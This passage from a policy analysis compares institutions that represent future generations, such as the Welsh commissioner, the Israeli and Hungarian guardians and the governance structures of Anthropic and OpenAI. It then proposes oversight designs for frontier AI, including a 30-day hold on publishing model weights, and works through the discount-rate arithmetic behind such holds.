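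Some people conclude that a mission-minded board cannot dismiss a popular chief executive, whatever its legal powers. Others conclude that OpenAI's board handled the dismissal badly. It gave Microsoft hardly any warning, went through two interim chief executives in three days, and never made a public case that employees could weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Both explanations seem partly right. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff, but employees could still have rebuilt much of the company at Microsoft within months.

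The directors had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who learn of important decisions that late can do little except punish the person who made them. Anthropic's trustees are better placed because they must be notified of some actions, and the outside evaluators now working in both companies could also alert them to problems.

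In other respects the trustees would face stronger opposition than OpenAI's board did. If their directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could use their 50.1 per cent to keep him on the board, in one of the three seats they control. The founders could then ask employees, who have votes, to help them overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way.

### The OpenAI Foundation

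In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the business and the right to appoint all its directors and remove them at any time. On paper, this gives the Foundation more power over the board than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust elects only four of seven directors.

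The Foundation is less independent than the trust, though. When the new structure began, almost all of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, so using their power to replace the company's directors would mostly have meant replacing themselves. The Foundation also depends on the company's success, because its shares in the company are the main source of money for its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees neither sit on the company's board nor hold its shares.

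OpenAI could not reorganise entirely on its own terms. In the United States, state attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several commitments:

- The Foundation keeps control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors.
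- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk limits would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
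- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

The second commitment is stricter than the balancing required of Anthropic's directors, who may weigh a safety risk against the revenue from a release. OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore the revenue. In practice they can still present a commercial argument as a safety one, for instance by claiming that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

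The committee's right to halt a release lets it delay that release with no fixed time limit. It could stop the company from publishing a model's weights, the decision that later people would be least able to reverse. The committee may not be able to halt a training run or the company's internal use of a model, since neither is a release, but it might try to do so by requiring safeguards.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He was the only Foundation director who did not start out on the company's board, so he had the most freedom to object. But the Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and a majority could replace them with people less inclined to use the committee's power.

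OpenAI's arrangement is clearly stronger on outside supervision. If the Foundation's directors neglected its charitable purpose, an attorney general could take them to court. Anthropic's trust is not a charity, and no comparable public official supervises it. However, attorneys general are politicians who answer to present voters, and the successors to Jennings and Bonta may care less about the commitments than they did.

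| Power | Anthropic's trust | The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| To speak | Advises the board and management | Can raise concerns with a board it appoints |
| To see documents | Receives notice of certain actions | The committee's chair receives what the company's directors see |
| To demand reasons | No known right to a reasoned reply | No separate right, though the committee can require safeguards |
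| To delay | Only through the directors it elects | The committee can halt a release |
| To sue | Probably not over how directors balance interests | Probably, as a large stockholder |
| To appoint | Four of seven directors | All directors |

The difference in the power to sue comes from Delaware law. Stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance competing interests only if they hold 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. The trust's single share has no claim on profits and would almost certainly not meet this threshold, whereas an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock would.

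The committee's right to halt a release looks the easiest of these powers to use. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares, which is why OpenAI's staff united against it in 2023. A three-week delay while engineers fix a fault would cost the company money but give employees little reason to walk out. There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release, so nobody knows whether OpenAI's managers would accept a halt when a competitor was about to release something better.

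## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases on the six powers. The UN and the EU have different powers, so each has its own row, and the same is true of the two AI companies. Israel's commissioner could delay a bill, much as OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. The Knesset left the commissioner's post empty when his term ended.

| Case | Began | Powers | Position in late 2026 | Best-documented effect |
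|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | 2001 | Speak, see documents, delay | Post empty from 2006, removed from the law in 2010 | The government dropped a plan to postpone a law on children with special needs |
| Hungary's ombudsman | 2008 | Speak, see documents, demand reasons, delay, sue | Became a deputy with far weaker powers in 2012 | The Supreme Court annulled the licence for a radar station |
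| Wales's commissioner | 2016 | Speak, see documents, demand reasons | Active | All 13 public services boards are working on climate risk assessments, up from about half |
| Finland's committee | 1993 | Speak, and a mild power to demand reasons | Active | Members mention the future in about one more sentence in every 300 |
| Courts | 1993, with the Philippine ruling | Sue, after which a judge may delay or overturn a decision | Open to some claimants in some countries | Germany tightened its climate targets within three months of a ruling |
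| UN envoy | Proposed in 2021 | Speak | Post never filled | None |
| EU commissioner | 2024 | Speak, from inside the Commission | Active | A strategy that creates no legal obligations |
| Japan's Future Design | 2012 | Speak | In use in Yahaba | In one experiment, 60 per cent of groups favoured later groups, compared with 28 per cent without the method |
| Anthropic's trust | 2023 | Speak, see some documents, appoint | Active | It elects four of seven directors, but has changed no decision that outsiders know of |
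| OpenAI Foundation | 2025 | Speak, see documents, delay, appoint, and probably sue | Active | None known, though its predecessor removed the chief executive for five days |

In Israel, Hungary and Germany, someone threatened to delay a particular decision or challenged it in court, and the decision changed. For the advisory bodies, the best evidence is about what people say or plan. This doesn't prove that advice achieves less, because a minister who quietly takes good advice usually leaves no public record, while a court that annuls a licence does.

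### Rose's survey

These cases include the best-known successes and failures, so they may not be typical. Rose's survey comes closest to a full count. He searched the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed as free in 2022. He relied on laws, reports and websites in English, French or German, and recorded which of a list of design features each proxy had. He found 25 proxies in 17 countries, and 16 of them, in 11 countries, still existed.

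Four of the nine independent guardians had survived, compared with 12 of the 16 other bodies. Stakeholder councils did best, with eight of ten surviving. Chance could explain the guardians' poor record. If nine of the 25 bodies had been closed at random, at least five of those closed would have been guardians about one time in seven.

The nine closed bodies had lasted nine years on average. In Rose's data, five of them closed within seven years, and a Swiss committee that lasted 26 years raises the average considerably. The expected lifespan of a new body might still be much longer than nine years, because the 16 surviving bodies were already 19 years old on average.

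The results also depend on how Rose counts institutions. He counts Hungary's ombudsman and the deputy who replaced him as two institutions, so one reform produces both a closure and a survival. He also counts Wales twice, because a temporary commissioner served from 2011 to 2015, before the present office opened. If each pair counts as one continuous institution, four of seven guardians survived.

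Rose's search probably missed some bodies because it covered only certain languages, and his definition leaves out others. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, describe commissions for future generations in five Indigenous kingdoms in Cameroon, which operate outside the formal state.

At least seven of Rose's 16 survivors were still operating in 2026. Averchenkova and colleagues list the Hungarian deputy and the guardians in Malta and Wales. Finland's committee was holding meetings. Rose and Hoffmann report that three German bodies continue, two with a wider brief that now explicitly includes the future. The status of the other nine is harder to confirm. The Balearic Islands passed a law in 2023 that provided for a new commission, but had not set it up by mid-2026.

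### The four with hard power

Only four of the 25 proxies ever had the power to force decision-makers to respond. Rose identifies them as Hungary's ombudsman, Israel's commissioner, the present Welsh commissioner and Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development. The first two no longer exist. The Welsh and Belgian bodies both existed in 2022, but Averchenkova and colleagues mention only the Welsh one as still operating with hard power.

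Two of the four hard-power bodies closed, compared with seven of the other 21. This is very weak evidence that hard power makes a body more likely to close. If either the Israeli or the Hungarian office had survived, the hard-power bodies would have had a lower closure rate than the rest.

The type of power may matter more. The Welsh and Belgian bodies can make others give reasons, whereas the Israeli and Hungarian ones could also delay decisions or go to court. Politicians may tolerate having to explain themselves much more readily than losing control over whether or when a decision takes effect. This explanation is plausible but rests on only two bodies of each type.

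### Whether strength leads to abolition

Several scholars have concluded from the Israeli and Hungarian cases that politicians will sooner or later abolish a strong guardian. Rose (2024) tests this claim on eight guardians in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, leaving out the temporary Welsh commissioner. He counts a guardian as strong if it has at least one hard power and is based on a law passed by parliament.

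| | Still active | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Wales | Israel, Hungary's ombudsman |
| Weak | Canada, Malta, Hungary's deputy | United Kingdom, France |

One of the three strong guardians survived, as did three of the five weak ones. If the four closures had been random, there would have been a 50% chance that at least two strong guardians closed. The table is therefore compatible with strength making no difference to survival.

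Rose concludes that guardians are most likely to last when they are neither too strong nor too weak, based on scoring their formal capacity out of 21. The Hungarian ombudsman scored 19, the Israeli commissioner 15 and the French council 6, while the four survivors scored between 9 and 13. However, the UK's Sustainable Development Commission closed with a score of 9, the same as Malta's guardian, which survived.

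The evidence that weaker proxies are more likely to close is more limited than it first appears. Rose writes that the four weakest of the 25 proxies have closed, but the fourth, the Swiss committee, has the same total score as four bodies that survive, including Finland's Committee for the Future. Another of the four, the temporary Welsh commissioner, was replaced by a stronger office. Only the French and Liechtenstein bodies remain as evidence for the claim.

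### Other explanations for survival

Changes of government explain some closures. A new British government stopped funding the Sustainable Development Commission, and Fidesz downgraded the Hungarian ombudsman after winning an election. Smith (2015), in *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations*, says that Israel's commissioner also fell out of favour when the administration changed. But most of the surviving bodies have been through several elections. A new government has an opportunity to close a proxy, but it still needs a reason. Some people interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues thought the May 2026 election might be a turning point for the Welsh commissioner, who was still at work in November.

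Dependence on the government for appointments and money doesn't seem to explain much about which bodies survived. Rose found that the two most independent guardians, in Israel and Hungary, both closed, but so did the British commission and the French council, which relied heavily on the government, especially for money. Rose recommends a balance in which guardians and politicians depend on each other. That sounds sensible but is hard to test, because almost any body that survives can look balanced afterwards.

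Public supporters might defend a threatened office. The people Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed most often said that support across the political parties protects such an office. Hungary fits this view poorly. Campaigners had spent years promoting its ombudsman, and all five parties in Parliament had backed the idea, but their 2007 agreement did not bind the party that won two-thirds of the seats in 2010.

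Israel's office had no campaign behind it at the start, but some people later tried to save it. For *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, Kopča (2024) interviewed Shoham's former deputy, Nira Lamay, who recalled letters from civil society groups and a petition asking the Supreme Court to have a new commissioner appointed. Neither worked. The post was empty by then, so supporters had to persuade the Knesset to act, which is harder than persuading it not to.

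The stakeholder councils are better evidence that supporters help. Rose suggests that the councils may be more stable because of their ties to employers, unions and other groups. But they also have few powers that would annoy a government, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

A body may also last because legislators get something from it. Finnish MPs' committee gives them prestige and a chance to learn. Lamay told Kopča that Israeli committee members welcomed help in improving their bills, but some politicians disliked how much press attention Shoham received. She wondered whether the office would have survived if he had spoken only to Knesset members.

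Lamay called the official explanation of cost an excuse. She was surprised that the Knesset had not appointed someone more agreeable. That would have been the easy solution if members had objected only to Shoham, so they probably disliked the office as well. Someone proposed moving the office into the Knesset's research department, but the department's head refused because of the controversy.

The Finnish committee lasted and the Israeli office did not, and the best explanation seems to be that legislators benefited from the committee but not from the office. This explains less about Hungary, where a party with enough votes to rewrite the constitution reorganised several watchdogs at once.

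Economic conditions when a guardian is created may matter too. Some philosophers doubt that a short-sighted democracy would ever create a strong one. Rose found that Israel and Hungary both did so when growth was below average and unemployment above average, while Wales acted in better times. Strong guardians can therefore be created even in bad conditions, but of these three only the Welsh one has lasted.

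### Four ways to fail

Rose's survey records whether a body exists, which is only one measure of success. A proxy can also fail while its office remains open.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Abolition | A term ends and nobody appoints a successor, sometimes years before the law changes |
| Starvation of funds | The body stops using powers it still has, loses staff, or sees its members resign |
| Being ignored | Recommendations receive no answer, or an answer with no action or date attached |
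| Compliance on paper | Plans and reports adopt the right language, but budgets and decisions stay the same |

A body can stop working long before it is formally abolished. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations stopped working in 1995, but according to Rose the decree that created it remained in force until 2003. Anyone who wants to save such a body therefore has reason to watch its appointments as well as the law.

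Underfunding is sometimes reversed. Malta's guardian had so little money in its first years that its members resigned, and the government then increased its budget and staff. In Wales, Brousseau-Navarro told Kopča that her office needed about £2.6 million a year and received about £1 million less. The office lost a fifth of its workforce in April 2024. It began no Section 20 reviews, its strongest power, between January 2022 and July 2026. A change in accounting rules also made reviews harder to fund, but such a long gap can be a sign of underfunding.

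Tracking how many of a proxy's recommendations decision-makers carry out can show whether they are ignoring it, and is much more informative than counting reports or meetings. The Welsh office reported that the government had carried out 59 per cent of the recommendations in the office's 2020 report. The figure was 93 per cent for cutting carbon emissions but only 24 per cent for harmful childhood experiences. However, the office did the counting itself, and ministers may have planned some of the measures anyway.

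Compliance only on paper is the hardest failure to detect, because the documents look like evidence of success. One test is whether a required assessment has ever led an organisation to change or drop a plan it already favoured. If every assessment supports the existing plan, officials are probably writing the assessments after they decide. Montana's new reviews of fossil fuel projects could easily work this way.

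A safeguard against one failure can make another more likely. A duty to respond makes a proxy harder to ignore, but a government can meet it by accepting a recommendation "in principle" and doing nothing. A power to delay is harder to evade with a formal reply, but it gives politicians more reason to abolish the office. Protected funding does not remove that danger. Rose and Hoffmann note that Hungary's ombudsman had a separate line in the state budget, which did not prevent the downgrade.

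### Effectiveness and legitimacy

In *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, Otten describes a dilemma behind many of these choices. Giving a body more power lets it do more for future people but also seems to make it less democratic. If both claims are true, a designer has to give up some effectiveness or some legitimacy.

Otten rejects the second claim, arguing that if democracy requires including the people whom decisions affect, a parliament that leaves out future generations already lacks some legitimacy. A representative who could veto laws that would seriously harm them would help correct this. The argument depends on disputed views about who should be included in a democracy. Even if it shows that people ought to accept the veto, a proxy's survival depends on whether they do, so the argument could have saved Shoham's office only by persuading members of the Knesset.

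The first claim is also open to doubt. Brousseau-Navarro told Kopča that public bodies speak more honestly to the Welsh office because it cannot punish them. She has an interest in defending her office's design, but her point is reasonable when officials want advice. It is much less persuasive when they have already decided to ignore the office. Formal power may also be hard to use. Shoham held back from delaying bills because he feared the reaction, so his strongest power was less useful in practice than in law.

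Smith argues that independent oversight is part of democracy, which has never consisted only of elections. Ancient Athens had overseers and auditors, some chosen by lot. He proposes that randomly selected citizens help a modern office judge complaints and set priorities. He thinks this would give the office support of its own, whereas Israel's office relied too much on one man's personality.

Public involvement might help keep an office open, but there is little evidence of this yet. Wales held a national conversation before passing its Act, yet few participants in the Senedd's later discussions knew much about it.

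The public may be less hostile to strong powers than politicians are. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Survey on Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (2024) covered six countries, and the popular options included a power to sue governments that neglect future people. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, more than 75 per cent of respondents supported institutions for future generations. But approving of an idea in a survey requires no sacrifice, and support might fall once an office blocked a popular tax cut.

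Averchenkova and colleagues suggest a compromise in which governments must consider a proxy's advice at critical stages and explain publicly when they reject it. Elected politicians would still make the decision, but they could receive the advice closer to the time they make it. Rose found that every proxy could help set the agenda, but fewer than half had access when officials drafted policy, and only Israel's commissioner had access when parliament adopted it.

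### No proper comparison

No study appears to have compared the policies of places that have a proxy with those of similar places that do not, in a way that could isolate the proxy's effect. Such a study would be difficult because there are few proxies, and the countries that create them may already care more about the future. Researchers would also have to agree on what to measure, and may have to wait a long time for results. One of Averchenkova and colleagues' interviewees thought the Welsh commissioner's impact took at least eight years to become measurable.

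Existing rankings do not show which designs work. Kopča describes a 2023 study by von Knebel that scored nine institutions from 0 to 5. Wales came first with 4.1, while Israel scored 1.5 and New Zealand's Commission for the Future, which closed in 1982, scored 1.2. But the score counted both power and longevity, so an institution earned part of its total simply by surviving.

The best comparisons so far concern smaller questions. The study of Finnish MPs' speeches and the Taiwanese survey on carbon taxes give good evidence about what people said, but neither measured changes in policy.

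Wales may offer better evidence. The Act covered 48 public bodies in 2021, according to Kopča, and about 55 by 2026. Researchers could check whether the late joiners' plans and budgets changed more once the duty applied to them than those of bodies already under the Act did over the same period. The sample would be tiny, and some late joiners may have prepared in advance. But rising living costs affected both groups, so the comparison would remove one of the main difficulties in judging the Act.

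## Designs that could carry over to frontier AI oversight

Hardly anyone has published a detailed plan for giving future people a place in the oversight of frontier AI. Writers on institutions for future generations mostly focus on the environment and public money. The June 2026 survey by Averchenkova and colleagues, for example, concentrates on climate change. Writers on AI regulation seldom ask who should speak for people not yet born. The foresight network and UN forum that Yusuf and colleagues proposed come closest to combining the two subjects, but neither could force a company to do anything.

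### Proposals to build on

The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, set out a general scheme for governments. They are longtermists, who think it tremendously important to improve the lives of the vast number of people still to come. They propose four reforms:

- Research institutes inside government that choose their own subjects and might have the power to make the legislature read and answer their reports.
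- Futures assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and advise on behalf of future generations.
- Posterity impact statements for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years.
- An upper house of parliament for future generations, whose members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later.

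John and MacAskill think governments could adopt everything except the upper house now. They prefer to start with mild reforms because they believe the Israeli and Hungarian offices were too powerful to last. But Congress closed one of their own examples, the US Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995 even though it had no formal powers. The office had advised Congress since 1972 and produced 750 studies, and in a 1990 survey 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful.

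Little of this work concerns companies. *Institutions for Future Generations*, a forum post from 2019, lists 33 designs. None mentions AI, and only one is aimed at companies, which would pay a tax in proportion to the damage they will probably do to future generations.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge hosted the secretariat of a British all-party parliamentary group for future generations. CSER announced that the group would combat "political short-termism" and focus on extreme technological risks. The group linked the interests of future people to dangerous technology within Parliament, but such groups are informal and can only voice opinions. The Welsh commissioner's office has also addressed AI, in a chapter of about three pages in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026).

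Recent papers that discuss AI and the long run mostly propose aims and principles. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments neglect slow problems in favour of visible ones and increasingly hand decisions to AI, until people can no longer take them back. Its remedies include deliberately slow decisions and protected budgets for prevention, though the Welsh Government has already rejected a mild version of such budgets. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* describes its suggestions as closer to proof of concept than to full proposals, a description that also fits the rest of the field.

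The literature on AI regulators has the opposite gap. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) lists coordinating, analysing, developing and investigating as roles a European AI agency might have, but not representing people. Stix also warns that new institutions are hard to change once established. If she is right, it will be easier to include a proxy for future generations when a legislature creates an AI regulator than to add one later.

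The five designs below adapt powers that other bodies have held. No government has tried any of them on frontier AI, although Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee resemble two of them.

### An advocate inside the regulator

A legislature could place an advocate for future people inside an AI regulator and require the regulator to answer the advocate's recommendations in writing. New York's new office and the European Commission's AI staff could each include such an advocate.

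The advocate would be most useful when the regulator writes rules, studies a company's safety framework or decides which models to examine. These decisions take weeks or months, which leaves time to exchange written reasons. A company can release a model in a day, so the advocate could rarely affect a particular release and would have to influence the rules for releases instead.

Posterity impact statements would give the advocate information to use. A bill introduced in the House of Lords in 2020 would have made British public bodies assess how a new policy would affect future generations at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they did not need to. An AI regulator could ask developers for a narrower statement, such as two pages on what the company could not undo if a release went wrong. Most companies could write this from work they have already done.

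The advocate would need to see everything the regulator receives, including confidential summaries of how companies use models internally. A small staff could do this work if it included people who can interpret safety tests and a lawyer who knows the regulator's powers.

The regulator is more likely to agree politely and change nothing than to refuse to answer. The Welsh Government often accepted recommendations "in principle" without changing anything. The law could prevent this by requiring the regulator either to accept a recommendation and set a date for acting on it, or to reject it and give a reason. A legislative committee could then question the regulator every year about missed dates and weak reasons, though this would not guarantee a change.

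### A short hold on irreversible steps

A proxy could have a suspensive veto, lasting perhaps 30 days, over irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights. The veto would also cover giving a complete copy of a very capable model to another company or a government, since the developer could not be sure of getting every copy back. It would not cover training runs or ordinary releases, because a company can stop or withdraw those.

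*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a good reason for keeping the list short. It argues that liberal institutions brought humanity through the Industrial Revolution and the atomic age by continually discovering better arrangements that nobody could have predicted. A 19th-century official, for example, could not have planned for coal miners' descendants to become ultrasound technicians. On this view, a proxy that held up every important decision would obstruct the process that has served people best. But that process depends on being able to correct mistakes, so it offers much less protection against an irreversible step.

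A company that uses a model to speed up AI research cannot take back what it discovers. But it may start such work several times a year, and a hold each time would amount to a licensing system. It seems better to leave these decisions to people inside the company, such as directors or evaluators.

The company would have to notify the proxy and let evaluators test the exact weights it planned to publish. The proxy would need specialists in biology and computer security on call, and engineers who could check whether retraining removes the model's safeguards. Before imposing a hold, the proxy should have to state in writing what it wants to find out and why 30 days might be enough, because a hold with no question to answer only postpones the risk.

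The veto probably would not survive many expensive holds that proved unnecessary. If one in a hundred held publications has a hidden grave error, the other 99 holds delay models that were safe to publish. AI companies cannot vote to abolish a proxy, as members of the Knesset could, but they can show those 99 cases to the people with that power.

The best protection is to limit the delay each hold can cause and make holds easy to challenge. The law could allow only one hold per model, end it automatically and require the proxy to publish its findings. John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes letting judges or a supermajority of legislators review a delay, so that a proxy could not obstruct something urgent. Only a court could act fast enough to review a 30-day hold.

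### Suing over broken safety promises

John and MacAskill explain that under environmental law, a builder who has to assess a project's environmental effects must also commit to a plan for reducing them, and can be liable for failing to carry it out. An AI company's safety framework is a similar plan. New York's attorney general will be able to penalise a company for breaking its framework. A right to sue would let a public guardian or a qualified association go to court when the attorney general does not.

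The right would be most valuable after a company has made a promise but before it does something irreversible. Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow outside testing before it publishes any weights, and an evaluator learns a week before publication that nobody has done the tests. A judge could order the company to wait until they are done. After publication, a court could only punish the company, although the prospect of punishment might make the next company more careful.

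The guardian would need lawyers who can act within days and engineers who can explain the evidence to a judge. It would also need a way to learn about breaches, such as access to incident reports and legal protection for employees and evaluators who report them.

Companies would probably respond by promising less. Their lawyers would probably advise them to replace "we will test" with "we aim to test". California's law lets a company change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later, so a company could drop a commitment just before acting against it. A legislature could require every framework to contain certain minimum commitments and make any weaker version wait 90 days before taking effect, with the old version binding the company until then.

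In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. In return, these developers would gain protection from liability in lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

A legislature could adopt both ideas, because Ball's protection concerns what customers do, while a claim over a broken promise concerns what the company did. It could withdraw the protection from any company that breaks a safety commitment. Published weights would still be a problem, because most of the harm they cause is likely to come from other people's misuse. Extending the protection to misuse by anyone who downloads a model would remove much of the company's legal reason to be careful.

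### A seat on the board

Outsiders rarely hear about a training run, a model's intended values or its use in research early enough to change the plan, but directors can ask about all three. A law could require the largest developers to accept directors appointed by an outside body, or a trust that elects directors. This would differ from Anthropic's trust, whose members choose their own successors.

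These directors would need the full board papers and a technical adviser whom the company does not pay. A retired judge may be good at noticing an evasive answer but cannot tell whether a safety test was sound. The law would also have to let the directors put safety ahead of stockholders' interests, as OpenAI's directors are already supposed to do on safety and security questions.

The most likely problem is that the director gradually comes to think like the rest of the board. A single director depends on colleagues for information, can always be outvoted and usually has to keep the board's discussions confidential. After two years of friendly meetings, objecting may seem pointless. Appointing at least two directors would help, as would giving them the right to send a written dissent to the regulator. They should serve one long term and accept no job or shares from an AI company for several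 years afterwards.

John proposes a way of paying members of a futures assembly that might also suit such directors. Each assembly would set a pension bonus for those who served 30 years earlier, based on how well they had protected future generations. Members in 2030 would want to satisfy those in 2060, who would judge them partly by what they expected the members of 2090 to reward. In theory, this chain could give members a reason to care about effects long after their deaths.

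The mathematics works only if members value their own bonus several times more than a bonus for their predecessors, expect to live long enough to enjoy it and believe that the scheme will survive. The last condition is hard to meet. The bodies in Rose's survey that had closed had lasted nine years on average, so a careful person would not count on a payment due in 30 years. John also acknowledges that each assembly could reward the one before it regardless of what it had done, though he expects the duties of the office and the threat of abolition to discourage this.

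Lock-in is another problem for the scheme. In Baumann's example of the Red and Blue ideologies, auditors who grew up after a permanent Red victory would pay a generous bonus to the people who had allowed it. The scheme may therefore reward good stewardship of roads or pensions but fail on the most important decisions about AI.

### A Future Design panel

Before a major release, a company could be required to present its plans to a panel whose members take the role of people living in 2060 and question those plans. The panel would need to meet several weeks before the release, while the company could still change its plans. It could also consider the values the company intends to train into its next model, since ordinary citizens may have as much to contribute on that subject as engineers.

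The panel would need a plain account of the safety tests and of what the company could later undo, and independent engineers to answer questions. John expects members of a futures assembly to spend about a year learning before they make policy. A company may replace its model more than once in that time, so a new panel for each release would not have time to learn the subject. A permanent assembly of the kind John and MacAskill propose could supply members who already knew it.

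John and MacAskill point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly's advice led to a referendum to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. This shows that randomly chosen people can influence a difficult decision. But Irish voters had the final say, whereas an AI company would be free to ignore a similar panel's advice.

The panel could easily become a performance. In the foreword to its annual report, Future Generations Wales presents a letter from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in the Wales of 2050, who thanks people for being bold. The office wrote the letter itself, so it is not evidence that future generations would approve. A company could likewise invent a future child who thanks it for releasing a model.

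To prevent this, an independent organiser should choose the members by lot and let them write their own report. The company should have to publish the report with a reply before the release. Some directors should also play people from 2060, because in the Japanese and Bangladeshi experiments the role strongly affected those who played it themselves.

### What a 30-day hold has to prevent

The hold is the most expensive of these designs for a company, and the following illustrative figures help show when it would be worth the cost. Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights, and each day of waiting costs the company and the model's future users $20 million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that publication would be a grave error and, if so, a 20 per cent chance that a 30-day review would prevent it.

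1. The hold costs 30 × $20 million, or $600 million.
2. The chance that it prevents a grave error is 1 per cent of 20 per cent, which is 0.2 per cent, or one in 500.
3. The hold pays only if the error would cause a loss of more than $600 million ÷ 0.002, or $300 billion.

A severe pandemic would easily exceed $300 billion, but most software failures would fall far short. A proxy with these figures should therefore impose a hold only when it has a specific reason to fear harm on the scale of a pandemic.

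A proxy should start with a short hold and extend it only if the first results give cause for concern. Suppose evaluators do most of their useful work early, so that ten days would give them a 15 per cent chance of preventing the error. A ten-day hold would cost $200 million and be worthwhile if the loss exceeded about $133 billion. The other 20 days would cost $400 million and add only five percentage points to that chance, so the extension would be worthwhile only if the loss exceeded $800 billion.

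### Why the mandate must settle discounting

The calculation so far assumes the loss would come soon. For a loss 100 years away, the answer depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future gains and losses. At a rate *r*, that loss must exceed $300 billion × (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰ to justify the same hold.

| Yearly discount rate | Loss in 100 years that would justify the hold |
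|---|---|
| 0% | $300 billion |
| 1% | About $811 billion |
| 3% | About $5.8 trillion |
| 5% | About $39 trillion |

Two proxies who agree on all the evidence, and expect a possible loss of $1 trillion in 100 years, could still reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. One could impose the hold using a discount rate of 1 per cent, while the other could use 3 per cent and let the company publish. If the law does not specify a rate, whoever holds the office chooses it, and a court hearing the company's appeal has no standard for judging that choice.

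Economists discount the future for two main reasons, which they often combine in the formula *r* = *δ* + *ηg*. The first, *δ*, is pure time preference, a preference for having good things sooner just because they come sooner. The second, *ηg*, reflects the expectation that future people will be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. *g* is the rate of economic growth, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

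John and MacAskill want posterity impact statements to use a pure time preference of zero. This seems right for a proxy, since an office that counts people for less because they are born later hardly represents them. But pure time preference is only part of the discount rate. If half of the 3 per cent is pure time preference and half reflects growth, removing the first half leaves a rate of 1.5 per cent, and the loss needed to justify the hold falls from $5.8 trillion to about $1.3 trillion.

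The adjustment for growth makes sense for a loss that money can repair, such as damage to a power grid, but not for a permanent loss of self-government. A mandate should therefore allow the adjustment only for losses that money can repair.

A rate of zero also causes problems if the proxy can look ahead without limit. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year would exceed $300 billion after three centuries, so the proxy could justify a hold over a fairly small harm just by assuming it would never end. At 3 per cent, the same endless loss is worth only about $33 billion today, too little to justify the hold.

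John and MacAskill would set no time limit. They would ignore a distant effect only when there is no reason to think a policy makes it more likely. In his later paper, John wants legislation to fix roughly how far ahead an assembly looks. Otherwise, assemblies could look 30 years ahead until 2059 and then switch to 60, leaving none responsible for people living between 2090 and 2120. A fixed period is better for a power to delay, because a company needs to know what the proxy may count against it.

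Rules would still be needed alongside financial markets. Baumann describes a proposal to give every citizen a security that pays out in a century, according to how much people then approve of what was done in the meantime. At a 3 per cent discount rate, $100 paid in a hundred years is worth about $5 today, which is a weak incentive. A reader of *Institutions for Future Generations*, which also raises the idea, asked what would stop someone from selling the security just before doing the damage.

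A workable mandate would therefore forbid discounting effects just because they occur later, allow an adjustment for economic growth only where money could repair the harm, and set how far into the future the proxy counts effects. The same rules should apply to the benefits of publishing a model. Even with these rules, nobody can reliably assign a monetary value to losing control of a government, so cost-benefit calculations are better for ruling out wasteful holds than for proving that a particular hold is justified.

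### If waiting harms future people too

Future people may have as much to gain from AI as to lose. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that access to AI should be a right across generations, with fair access for people alive now and protection for the environment and infrastructure that later users will need. A proxy for future generations who accepted this argument would sometimes have to oppose delaying AI.

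However, most of the harm from a short delay would fall on people alive now. If a 30-day hold postpones a cure by a month, patients who die that month will never receive it, while people born in 2100 will have it either way. Even if one hold set the whole economy back by a month, which is very unlikely, people in 2126 would be less than 0.2 per cent poorer at a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. The objection is therefore strong against a long moratorium but weak against a hold that ends automatically. Sick people have a stronger complaint against the hold than future generations do, and a proxy for future generations should not weigh that complaint alone.

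Waiting can also permanently close off an opportunity. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, finm (2026) points out that some agreements are possible only while people are uncertain. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, two countries that don't know which of them will lead in AI might agree now to share the gains, but a clear winner would have little reason to. A proxy that always chose to wait could miss such a chance, though a hold on publishing one model's weights would hardly ever interfere with this kind of agreement.

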